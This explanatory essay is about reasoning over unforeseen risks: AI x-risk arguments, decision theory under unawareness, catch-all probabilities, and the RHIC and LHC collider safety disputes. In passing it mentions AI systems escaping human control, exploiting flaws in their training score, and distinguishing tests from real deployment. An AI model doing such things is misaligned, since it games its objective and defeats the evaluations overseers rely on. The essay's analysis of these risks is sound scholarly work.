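# Unknown Unknowns in AI Risk: Telling Sound Arguments from Unfalsifiable Alarm

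## What are unknown unknowns, and what part do they play in arguments about AI?

An unknown unknown is a possibility that matters to a decision but that the people deciding have not thought of. In ordinary uncertainty, people know what they are unsure about. A family planning a picnic does not know whether it will rain, but they can check a forecast because they have thought of rain. Engineers were already using the term "unknown unknown" in the 1950s, as Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde note in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. Researchers in economics, security studies and ecology have since adopted it.

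The idea comes up constantly in debates about AI. People who warn about advanced AI usually list dangers, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Many add that the list is surely incomplete, and that what finally goes wrong may be something nobody has written down. Critics reply that a danger nobody can describe is no reason to act. Both sides appeal to ignorance, and it is hard to say when ignorance is a reason to believe or do something.

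### The grid of knowns and unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. A reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, since some reports denied a direct link. According to the transcript of CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld answered that reports of something not having happened always interested him. He distinguished known knowns, which we know we know, from known unknowns, which we know we do not know, and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", which he said tend to cause the trouble. He would not say whether the Iraqi link was an unknown unknown when asked. When a reporter objected that the question was whether he had evidence, Rumsfeld replied that he could have said that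 the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

The objection was fair, because Rumsfeld had answered a question about a particular fact with a general truth about the limits of knowledge. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he traces the idea to William Graham, a former head of NASA who served with him in the late 1990s on a commission studying ballistic missile threats. Its members worried that intelligence briefers who had no information about an activity inferred that it had not happened and would not happen. This led analysts to misjudge some countries' missiles, which turned out to be more advanced than they had believed. People have therefore used the same words both to correct false reassurance and to avoid a request for evidence.

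Rumsfeld named three of the four categories in what risk analysts call the Rumsfeld matrix, which sorts risks by whether people have them in mind and whether people understand them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) filled in the matrix with AI risks, roughly as follows.

| | People have it in mind | People do not have it in mind |
|---|---|---|
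| **They understand it** | Known known: a system exploits a flaw in the score that training pushes it to maximise, in a way testers can reproduce | Unknown known: theory covers an unusual case, but the usual tests miss it |
| **They do not understand it** | Known unknown: developers expect sudden gains in ability without knowing what form these will take | Unknown unknown: several factors combine into a new kind of failure, for which no data or earlier sign exists |

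The last cell of the grid holds a description, while the others hold examples, because naming one of your own unknown unknowns moves it to another cell. Real examples come from the past or from what other people don't know.

"Unknown" always means unknown to someone. Rumsfeld's example in his memoir is the attack of 11 September 2001, which the nineteen hijackers expected. Faulkner and colleagues make the point with roulette. A gambler who has only seen European wheels, which have pockets numbered 1 to 36 and a single 0, sits down at an American one, which also has a 00. She gives each of the 37 outcomes she can think of a chance of 1 in 37. Her figures add up to exactly one, so she can't tell from the arithmetic that a pocket is missing, though the croupier could have told her. Another gambler knows both wheels but wrongly takes this one for European and rules out 00. If the ball lands in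 00, both are surprised, but he had thought of the possibility and could have checked.

What counts as an unknown unknown depends on the time as well as the person. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to surprising and serious events in the oil industry, reports that until about 1960 specialists believed natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they had used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that every hydrocarbon gas can explode in the open air.

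### Three different hazards under one name

In everyday use, "unknown unknown" covers three situations that have little in common except that they surprise people. Aven (2015) separates them in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, arguing that they call for different measures.

In the strictest sense, an unknown unknown is a hazard that nobody has thought of. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives a new type of virus as an example, and considers such events not very likely in an industry like its own, which has strong knowledge and long experience. That reasoning doesn't apply to advanced AI, which has no long record and no settled theory.

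More often, some people know of the hazard but the people making the decision do not. In an example from the association's guide, a man called John drinks every day from a container that normally holds water. One day it holds poison, a possibility he had never considered, although other people know that such things happen. A conversation with the right person would have been enough to save him, and he didn't need to imagine the danger himself.

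The remaining case is a known hazard that people underrate. Suppose analysts had listed the poisonous liquids that might get into John's container, but dismissed one of them for a physical reason that turned out to be wrong. That poison would have surprised them too, even though it was on their list. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett call this an underappreciated risk in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper that draws on NASA's safety handbook. They classify both space shuttle disasters this way. *Challenger* broke up after hot gas escaped past a seal in a booster rocket, and *Columbia* after a piece of insulating foam punctured its wing. Engineers already knew before each accident that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. But a run of successful flights had made the engineers overconfident, and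 they had not properly validated the models they relied on.

The shuttle disasters are therefore good evidence that organisations discount warnings, not that disasters come from hazards nobody had noticed. The remedy is to weigh known hazards better, and a longer list of imagined ones would not have helped either crew.

### Estimates, base rates, safety cases and risk registers

A probability estimate expresses how strongly someone believes, given what they know, that something will happen. If a commuter puts the chance of missing tomorrow's train at 5 percent, she judges it about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, five of which are red. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, which uses the urn to explain the idea, also points out that the number doesn't show how much knowledge supports it. Most people would give heads a 50 percent chance on an ordinary coin they can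 see, and probably the same on a hidden coin that might not be normal. A great deal of experience supports the first estimate, but almost nothing supports the second. Any bare percentage that someone attaches to an AI catastrophe likewise leaves out how much knowledge is behind it.

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. To estimate whether builders will finish your new kitchen on time, you might start with how many of your neighbours' kitchens they finished on time, then adjust for whatever is unusual about yours. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the set of cases, and the choice can matter a lot. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 rocket launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 9 percent. But for nineteen launch systems that entered service in those years, around 28 percent of the first few flights failed to reach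 orbit, compared with 7 percent of all their flights, so an insurer who used the overall figure to price a new rocket's first flight would underestimate the risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. Parents who let a ten-year-old walk to school alone have an informal one. The child knows the way, a warden minds the only busy crossing, and nothing went wrong on ten trial walks with a parent following behind. The argument fails if the warden goes home early, and it covers only that route at that hour, not a trip across town. Wisakanto and colleagues see both weaknesses in safety cases for AI, where one faulty step can invalidate the whole argument and assessors are tempted to define a convenient setting narrower than the one in which people will use the system.

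A risk register is a maintained list of identified risks, each with an estimate, a person responsible and planned measures. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might list a one-in-four chance of rain, with the bride's brother responsible for hiring a marquee, and a one-in-twenty chance of a late caterer, with the groom responsible for keeping a second number to hand. The list stops people from forgetting risks they have already thought of, and from assuming that someone else is dealing with them. It cannot include risks that nobody has thought of.

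### The argument that something unforeseen will go wrong

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out a compact version of the case for alarm ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future). With the growth in abilities made explicit, and with the conclusion that people often draw from it, the argument runs like this:

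1. Developers train AI systems; they do not design them part by part.
2. As a result, nobody understands well how the systems work inside.
3. People are more likely to get undesired results from a technology they do not understand than from one they do.
4. The abilities of AI systems are growing, and the more a system can do, the more harm it can cause when it goes wrong.
5. Therefore advanced AI will cause a disaster in some way that nobody has foreseen.

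The claim about training describes current practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, explains that these models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Each time a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, and useful patterns emerge from these adjustments. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast this with a power grid, where an engineer can draw the generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the figures. A neural network can't be divided into components like these.

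It follows fairly directly that AI models are poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that their inner workings "remain poorly understood" and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. There is also little doubt that their capabilities are growing. By early 2026, leading systems were passing professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT appeared three years earlier.

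The link between poor understanding and undesired results is more open to dispute. Grace and colleagues raise the objection that drug developers seem to work largely by trial and error, with little grasp of mechanism, so AI may be less unusual than it looks. One answer is that medicine makes up for its ignorance with clinical trials, while trials of AI are a weaker substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, a problem that drug trials do not have. This answer supports the claim that AI is riskier than a technology its makers understand or can test thoroughly, and that claim seems sound.

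The last step is the weak one, because a catastrophe can become more likely without becoming likely. The second objection in Grace and colleagues is that the argument gives no size for the effect. Suppose a well-understood technology had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and ignorance made that a hundred times more likely. The chance would then be one in ten thousand, which might well justify expensive precautions but is nowhere near enough to conclude that a catastrophe "will" happen. The phrase "go wrong" is also ambiguous. Some AI system will almost certainly have a fault its makers did not foresee, as most large software does. The first four steps have little bearing on whether such a fault would be catastrophic, or whether people would find it too late to correct it.

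The opposite argument starts from the same ignorance:

1. Nobody can foresee what advanced AI will do.
2. So nobody can describe, on good grounds, how it would cause a disaster.
3. A danger that nobody can describe on good grounds is no reason to worry.
4. Therefore there is no reason to worry about AI.

The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in 2023 over whether Cowen had reasoned in something like this way. The argument's weak point is the claim that a danger counts only if someone can describe it. John could not have described the poison. Rumsfeld's missile briefers reasoned in much the same way when they concluded from a lack of information that there was nothing to fear. People can also expect an event without being able to say what it will be. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association observes that a major accident on a particular platform will usually surprise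 the people who run it, while an analyst looking at the whole industry over ten years may reasonably expect one somewhere.

The reassuring side still has a point, because precaution also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may introduce useless or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. We cannot conclude from ignorance alone which mistake is worse.

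Both arguments start from the admission that nobody can see what is coming, but they reach opposite conclusions, so the admission alone can't support either one. Each also needs a claim about how often unforeseen things turn out badly in cases like this one, and people making either argument tend to leave that claim out. The alarmed argument is less empty because it at least contains facts about how developers build AI, whereas the reassuring one would read the same if "railways" or "asbestos" replaced "AI". But critics can fairly complain that the alarmed argument seems compatible with anything anyone might observe, and the same complaint applies to a reassurance that no warning sign could change.

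Saying that new rockets hold surprises tells us little until someone counts the first flights and finds that they fail four times as often as flights in general. Arguments about unforeseen dangers from AI seem to lack this kind of support. What support would a warning about such dangers, or a confident dismissal of them, need to be more than a statement of ignorance?

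## How can anyone reason about possibilities that nobody has thought of?

Nobody can describe a danger that nobody has thought of, so the most obvious evidence for a danger, a description of it, is missing. Economists and philosophers study this problem as "unawareness", which means not having a relevant possibility in mind at all. Several argue that people can reason about their own unawareness, but they disagree about how, and about whether anyone can quantify it.

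### Why decision theory needs a complete list

Under standard decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, illustrates this with a conservationist who could release a moth to eat an invasive cactus, an example loosely based on events in Australia in the 1920s. She thinks of two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't. Suppose she assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and values getting rid of the cactus at 100, a failed release at −10 and doing nothing at 0. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−10) = 89, which is higher than 0, so she should release it.

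She has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Suppose she had given this a probability of 0.1 and a value of −1,000, and had scaled down her other two probabilities in proportion, to 0.81 and 0.09. The expected utility would then have been about −20, so she should not have released the moth. She could not have detected the omission from her first calculation, because the probabilities already added up to one, like those of the roulette player who had never seen a 00. More evidence might not have helped either. In the standard theory, learning means ruling out possibilities on the list and redistributing their probability among the others on the list, so a missing possibility receives none of it.

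In the real episode, the moth destroyed the cactus and things turned out well, though some other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly. People can also fail to foresee good outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal didn't know it would affect the climate less, which is now one of the best reasons for their choice.

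### Learning from past surprises

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin begin by proving that, in their model, a player who has in mind only some of the ways a game could go can never believe that she is unaware of anything. She believes a statement if it is true in every course of play she considers possible. She can check the statement "there is a possibility I have missed" only against the possibilities she has in mind, and she has not missed any of those.

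Real people believe this about themselves all the time, so they must get there by some route other than deduction from their own list. Grant and Quiggin's answer is induction, or generalising from experience:

1. The player remembers discovering possibilities that she had not considered before.
2. She therefore knows that "there is a possibility I have missed" was true of her at those earlier times.
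3. She has never found the statement to be false.
4. Past experience supports a statement that has been true before and that she has never found false, just as past sunrises support the expectation of another one.
5. So she has inductive support for thinking that there is a possibility she has missed now, although she can't say what it is.

Comparing people supports the same conclusion. Suppose a buyer and an owner are negotiating the sale of a firm. Only the buyer has thought of a business opportunity that would raise the firm's value, and only the owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower it. Both want the deal because each believes the terms favor them. But each can also see that the other has missed something, and if neither has reason to claim better foresight, each should suspect that they have missed something too. Grant and Quiggin think this is a good reason not to trade.

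The argument seems sound, but it proves less than it appears to. The player has never found the statement false because she would need the complete list of possibilities to do so. One surprise is therefore enough to support "there are more", and no later run of uneventful years can count against it. We also can't infer from it how many possibilities are missing, whether they matter, or whether they are bad. Grant and Quiggin themselves discuss research funding, which is meant to produce discoveries that nobody foresaw. They also accept that their reasoning could be "paralyzing" if people took it to an extreme.

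Grant and Quiggin avoid paralysis by asking only whether the list of possibilities leaves out any that would change the value of the decision at hand. Experience can support either answer. Suppose a player has found that nothing important ever took her by surprise within three moves. If the game now has three moves left, she has inductive grounds for thinking that her list contains everything that matters. Their general rule, the Small World Principle, is to treat the list as complete when experience suggests that what remains of the problem is simple enough. They admit that surprises are still possible under this rule. A companion paper, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), applies the same distinction to public policy and derives two forms of the precautionary principle from it. They say that an analysis of the known possibilities may be complete for practical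 purposes when people have taken an action many times and a well-developed theory covers it.

By the same kind of reasoning, a baker making her thousandth loaf can conclude that she has probably thought of everything, while the first people to use a radical new technology can conclude that they probably haven't. Steele and Stefánsson also treat novelty and complexity as the signs that people may have missed something. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on anything like the scale needed to counter climate change.

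Familiarity can mislead, as it misled the specialists who trusted their small-scale experiments with natural gas. A long record supports the claim that nothing relevant is missing only for conditions like those the record covers.

### The trouble with "something else"

The simplest way to allow for missing possibilities is to add "something not on our list" to the list. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. It lets the probabilities add up to one without assuming that anyone has thought of everything.

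A probability set aside for unknown possibilities is hard to update when new evidence arrives. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has disease A or disease B, gives each a probability of 45 percent, and keeps 10 percent for something else. A test comes back positive, as it does for 80 percent of people with A and 20 percent of people with B, so A is now four times as likely as B. But the new probability of "something else" depends on how often people with it test positive. If they never do, it drops to zero. If they always do, it rises to about 18 percent, and if half of them do, it stays at exactly 10. A doctor who has no idea what the something else might be can't tell whether the test has made it more or less likely.

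Philosophers of science have complained about this for decades. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all, and several later writers concluded that Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of updating probabilities on evidence, needs amending to do without the catch-all. Chloé de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks they gave up on it too soon. De Canson imagines someone who has never heard of short stories and wonders whether a wrapped book from a friend is a novel or a collection of poems. If the friend loves experimental literature, the recipient may have good reason to think it is neither. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many fashionable theories her predecessors abandoned may reasonably think that nobody has yet formulated the true theory. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. Someone who has never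 talked about books with the friend has no idea whether a novel is likelier than poems, even though she knows what both are.

These examples show that people can sometimes judge how likely "something else" is without knowing what it is. But in both cases they know a good deal about where it would come from, either the friend's taste or the history of physics. Without knowing the friend's taste, the person with the parcel would be no better off than the doctor. Similarly, it would help the doctor a great deal to know how many earlier patients with a positive test turned out to have a disease that was not on their doctor's first list.

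### What should change when the list grows?

Philosophers call the discovery of a missing possibility "awareness growth". De Canson argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can handle it. Anyone who can think "novel" and "poems" can also think "neither", so on this view everyone with an incomplete list already has a catch-all. When the recipient hears about short stories, they split "neither" into "short stories" and "something else", and leave the other entries unchanged.

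Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this describes everyone. The conservationist with her two possibilities had set aside no probability for others, so a model that gives her a catch-all describes a wiser person's view of her problem rather than her own. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, they therefore treat awareness growth as replacing an old set of possibilities with a new one, and ask what should carry over. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had proposed a rule for this, Reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their probabilities relative to one another. Under this rule, a filmgoer who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French should still think so after realising that it might be a drama, and not only a thriller or a comedy. The conservationist's revised figures also followed the rule, since 0.81 is still nine times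 0.09.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is attractive but deny that rationality always requires it. Suppose a shop manager finds £100 missing from the till and thinks the new cashier is three times as likely to be a thief as to be honest. A colleague then points out that the owner might have taken the money to pay the window cleaner, which the manager hadn't considered. Nobody knows whether the owner did, but the manager now has an innocent explanation to consider, and three to one seems too harsh. Similarly, analysts who discover a new way for a system to fail can't always just add it to their list, because it may change what they should think about the failures already there.

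Steele and Stefánsson allow a catch-all only to people who suspect that their own list is incomplete. They also propose a constraint on it, Awareness Reflection, which requires your probability now to equal the probability you expect to have after becoming more aware, if nothing else changes. Someone planning a day at the beach might give sun 0.4, cloud 0.4 and some weather she hasn't thought of 0.2. If she expects to raise the last figure to 0.3 once she finds out what that weather is, she should raise it today. Otherwise a bookmaker could sell her a series of bets on which she is certain to lose money. The constraint applies equally to people who are sure the unknown will turn out to be terrible and to people who are sure it will turn out to be nothing, since both should already hold the opinion they expect to reach. But it only requires consistency, so someone who starts with 0.01 and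 expects to stay there also satisfies it.

A catch-all can change a real decision. Steele and Stefánsson describe a policymaker who would prefer to go ahead with solar geoengineering in every scenario she can spell out, but who reasonably decides against it because of what she can't spell out. She might point out that the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to harm nature and society. That seems fair, but if nothing limits how likely or how bad the catch-all is, she could use it to reject anything, including doing nothing about climate change. Her claim about past technologies guards against this because other people can check it.

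### Theories that nobody had thought of

Science offers one track record of this kind. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they can think of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals that fitted the evidence available at the time and that later scientists came to accept. Much of the book concerns heredity, where Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a mechanism without thinking of alternatives that biologists later took seriously. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious rivals too, at least when they theorise about things far removed from observation.

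This is close to Grant and Quiggin's induction, but it has more content, because it concerns a particular group doing a particular kind of work, and historians can dispute the cases. A common reply, defended by the philosopher Michael Devitt, is that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of nineteenth-century biologists are a poor guide to what their successors will miss. Grant and Quiggin allow for similar progress. They liken their argument to an older one by Larry Laudan, who held that a theory's success is no evidence of its truth because so many successful theories have turned out to be false. But they assume that people's awareness grows over time, so that their picture of the world gradually approaches the true one.

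Fundamental surprises should be getting rarer in fields with good methods if Devitt is right, but should keep coming if Stanford is. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because it is unclear what counts as a fundamental surprise, but both sides can at least look at the same record.

### One chance in thirty

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the probability of a much larger catch-all. He gives about a 1 in 30 chance that some unforeseen risk of human making will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, counting permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. In an online forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Michael Aird found this figure surprisingly high compared with the others in the book. It is about 33 times Ord's estimate for either nuclear war or climate change.

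Ord argues inductively for worrying about unforeseen risks. If someone had asked the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, he argues, they would have missed most of those in his book. They could hardly have included nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. In a 2015 report, however, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a similar category, "unknown consequences", a 0.1 percent chance over a century, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Ord writes that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thought that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and the thirtyfold gap between the two estimates suggests that Aird was right.

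In the comments on Aird's post, a reader named Tobias objected that Ord's estimates for unforeseen risks and engineered pandemics seemed too high. He argued that if each of these risks had a 3 percent chance of wiping everyone out, we should expect to see smaller versions that kill perhaps a tenth of humanity much more often, and we don't. Wars do follow this pattern, with many small ones for every very large one.

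Other participants gave two main answers. One was that most of the danger probably comes from technologies that don't exist yet, so their smaller accidents have had no chance to happen. The other was that some dangers have no smaller version, such as a physics experiment whose worst imaginable failure would kill everybody. Since people notice the dangers that do produce small disasters, the dangers that remain unforeseen should disproportionately be ones that give no warning.

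That last argument is clever, but it makes the absence of small disasters look like just what a believer in unforeseen catastrophe should expect. Another participant argued, more convincingly, that this absence should make us think partly that unforeseen risks don't come in small versions, and partly that they are unlikely. A world without unforeseen risks would certainly have no small disasters from them, while a world with such risks might have some, so the absence must count at least slightly against them. It counts for very little where the technology doesn't exist yet, and the same participant expected that new technologies would usually cause small disasters before large ones. Even nuclear weapons did so, with two bombs dropped on cities before anyone had an arsenal of thousands.

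The argument about 1930 also has a gap. It shows that people keep discovering new existential risks, perhaps several in a century, but not how often such risks end in existential catastrophe, which has never happened so far. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 therefore also depends on a judgement about how dangerous future technologies will be. That judgement may be good, but it doesn't come from the record of discoveries, and nobody will be able to check the estimate against a long run of similar centuries.

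### Giving a catch-all a chance to be wrong

The discoveries are easier to work with, because people can count them. Steele and Stefánsson mention a branch of statistics that deals with sampling species when some are still unknown. Suppose an entomologist has set the same traps in the same wood for ten summers and caught between six and ten new species of beetle each time. She would almost certainly be right to say that the wood contains beetles nobody has recorded, but no catch could disprove it. Without knowing what the beetles will look like, she can also make a testable prediction that next summer's traps will catch at least five species missing from her list, which would be wrong if they caught fewer.

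She can make the riskier prediction because she has fixed the wood, the traps, the list and what counts as a new species, and because she has ten years of results. People who worry about unforeseen failures in AI could do the same. For example, they might predict that the next hundred incident reports about AI coding assistants will include at least three kinds of failure that the developers had not listed beforehand. Someone who believes that the developers have thought of everything should be willing to predict none. Predicting new kinds of failure is different from predicting how much harm they will do, so anyone who expects a disaster also needs a record of how serious earlier surprises were. Fifty reports in a row with nothing new would still be evidence against the worriers' view, and three new kinds of failure in the first ten would show that the developers had not thought of everything.

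## How much does the chance of a flawed argument change a risk estimate?

When experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they mean the chance if their reasoning is right, but that reasoning may contain a mistake nobody has noticed. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), how much this possibility should change the estimate depends mostly on how extreme the original estimate was.

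### From one in a billion to one in a million

The argument behind an estimate is either sound or flawed. A catastrophe can happen in either case, so its total probability is the sum of two terms:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

The experts' report gives only one of these numbers, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues take a report that puts it at one in a billion. They suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also only one in a thousand.

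Among a million reports like this one, each about a different danger, about 1,000 would contain a serious flaw, and one of those 1,000 dangers would turn into a catastrophe. The other 999,000 arguments would be sound, and their dangers would together cause about 0.001 catastrophes on average. So the chance for any one report is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure printed in it. If the catastrophe does happen, the argument was almost certainly flawed. The same reasoning applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, since that only reduces the contribution from sound arguments to zero.

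One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the experts' argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found biomedical journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 articles. The study estimated that the figure would have been between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. But a safety report that several groups of physicists have checked isn't much like an average medical paper, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may make fewer mistakes.

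### Theory, model and calculation

Dividing an argument into parts makes it easier to judge how likely it is to fail. Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers start from a theory of gravity. They build a model by deciding which bodies to include and measuring their positions, speeds and masses, then calculate the orbits. The argument is sound only if all three parts hold up. If each part had a 99 percent chance of holding up, the whole argument would have about a 97 percent chance.

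In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and how it conducts heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Its actual age is about 4.5 billion years. His theory left out the heat that radioactive decay produces inside the Earth, because nobody knew about radioactivity at the time. His mistake came from an unknown unknown, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed it.

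The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, which the United States carried out in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, had an adequate theory but a bad model. They expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The designers were experts in a hard science who knew the stakes were high.

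Calculations fail more often than people might expect. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong drug dose roughly 1 to 2 percent of the time. Ord and colleagues conclude that one in a thousand is not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst slips in any simple calculation.

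Not every error matters, though. An error that doubled a one-in-a-billion risk would leave it at only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues allow for this by asking only whether a theory or model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand. So error counts from hospitals and journals can't be used as the chance of a serious flaw, because they include many mistakes that would not change a safety report's conclusion.

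### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, was about to start colliding gold nuclei. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of "strange matter" that could convert other nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues replied for the laboratory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and very small pieces of it would have to last long enough, be negatively charged, and be something the collider could make. The physicists gave reasons for thinking each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

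In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz noticed a weakness in the comparison with the Moon. Cosmic rays hit the Moon so fast that any strangelet they created would keep moving and probably break up, but a head-on collision between two beams could leave a strangelet almost at rest. So they considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. From this they calculated that the chance of a year of running RHIC destroying the Earth was at most about two in a billion.

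Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the limit.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for such errors. He pointed out, for example, that a strangelet might last between a millionth of a second and a million years. One created in the collider could then destroy the Earth, while one created in space would almost always decay before it reached a star. He wrote that in ordinary research scientists rightly ignore ideas with a 1 percent chance of being true, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when an experiment might destroy the world.

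In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent asked whether the limits on the risk would be reassuring even if they were right. The limit derived from exploding stars was two in a hundred million over RHIC's planned ten years. Multiplied by a population of six billion, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that the figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, and that the true risk might be zero. The Brookhaven physicists had originally described even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew such remarks and based their case on theory.

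In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom found a different gap. People had taken the Earth's long survival as evidence that cosmic rays don't trigger disasters, but observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see a long, quiet past even if such disasters were common. The survival of the other planets and very old stars is evidence without this problem, since we would still be here to notice if they had collapsed. It doesn't help with "vacuum decay", in which a collision would change empty space into a different state. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

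Tegmark and Bostrom tried to complete the argument by using the date the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that colliders had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of destroying the Earth. By then RHIC had been running for five years, justified by the incomplete argument.

The repair may also have been flawed. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent wrote that it contained a "fundamental error". He argued that if disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving any given period doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's formation date isn't evidence about that rate. This seems right for strangelets and black holes but weaker for vacuum decay, the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the date, because vacuum decay would stop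 planets from forming as well as destroy existing ones. Kent also objected that they had assumed natural collisions were a thousand times more likely than colliders to cause a disaster, when the cautious version of the Brookhaven analysis supported only a factor of ten.

### Arguments that back each other up

The dispute moved to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the physics laboratory CERN was building near Geneva, and to the fear that it would create tiny black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN report then relied on Hawking radiation, a process nobody has observed that should make small black holes evaporate at once.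 In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned further work.

That work included *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Cosmic rays, they calculated, have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, and about 10³¹ across the visible universe. As with strangelets, though, black holes from cosmic rays would move fast, whereas some from the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this difficulty in layers, each of which assumes that the ones before it have failed:

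1. Several lines of theory imply that tiny black holes would decay almost instantly.
2. If they didn't decay, most would start with an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. The danger therefore requires black holes that lose their charge without decaying, and no known theory gives a consistent account of how they could.
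3. If they were stable and uncharged anyway, they might grow too slowly to threaten the Earth while the Sun lasts. If they grew faster, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

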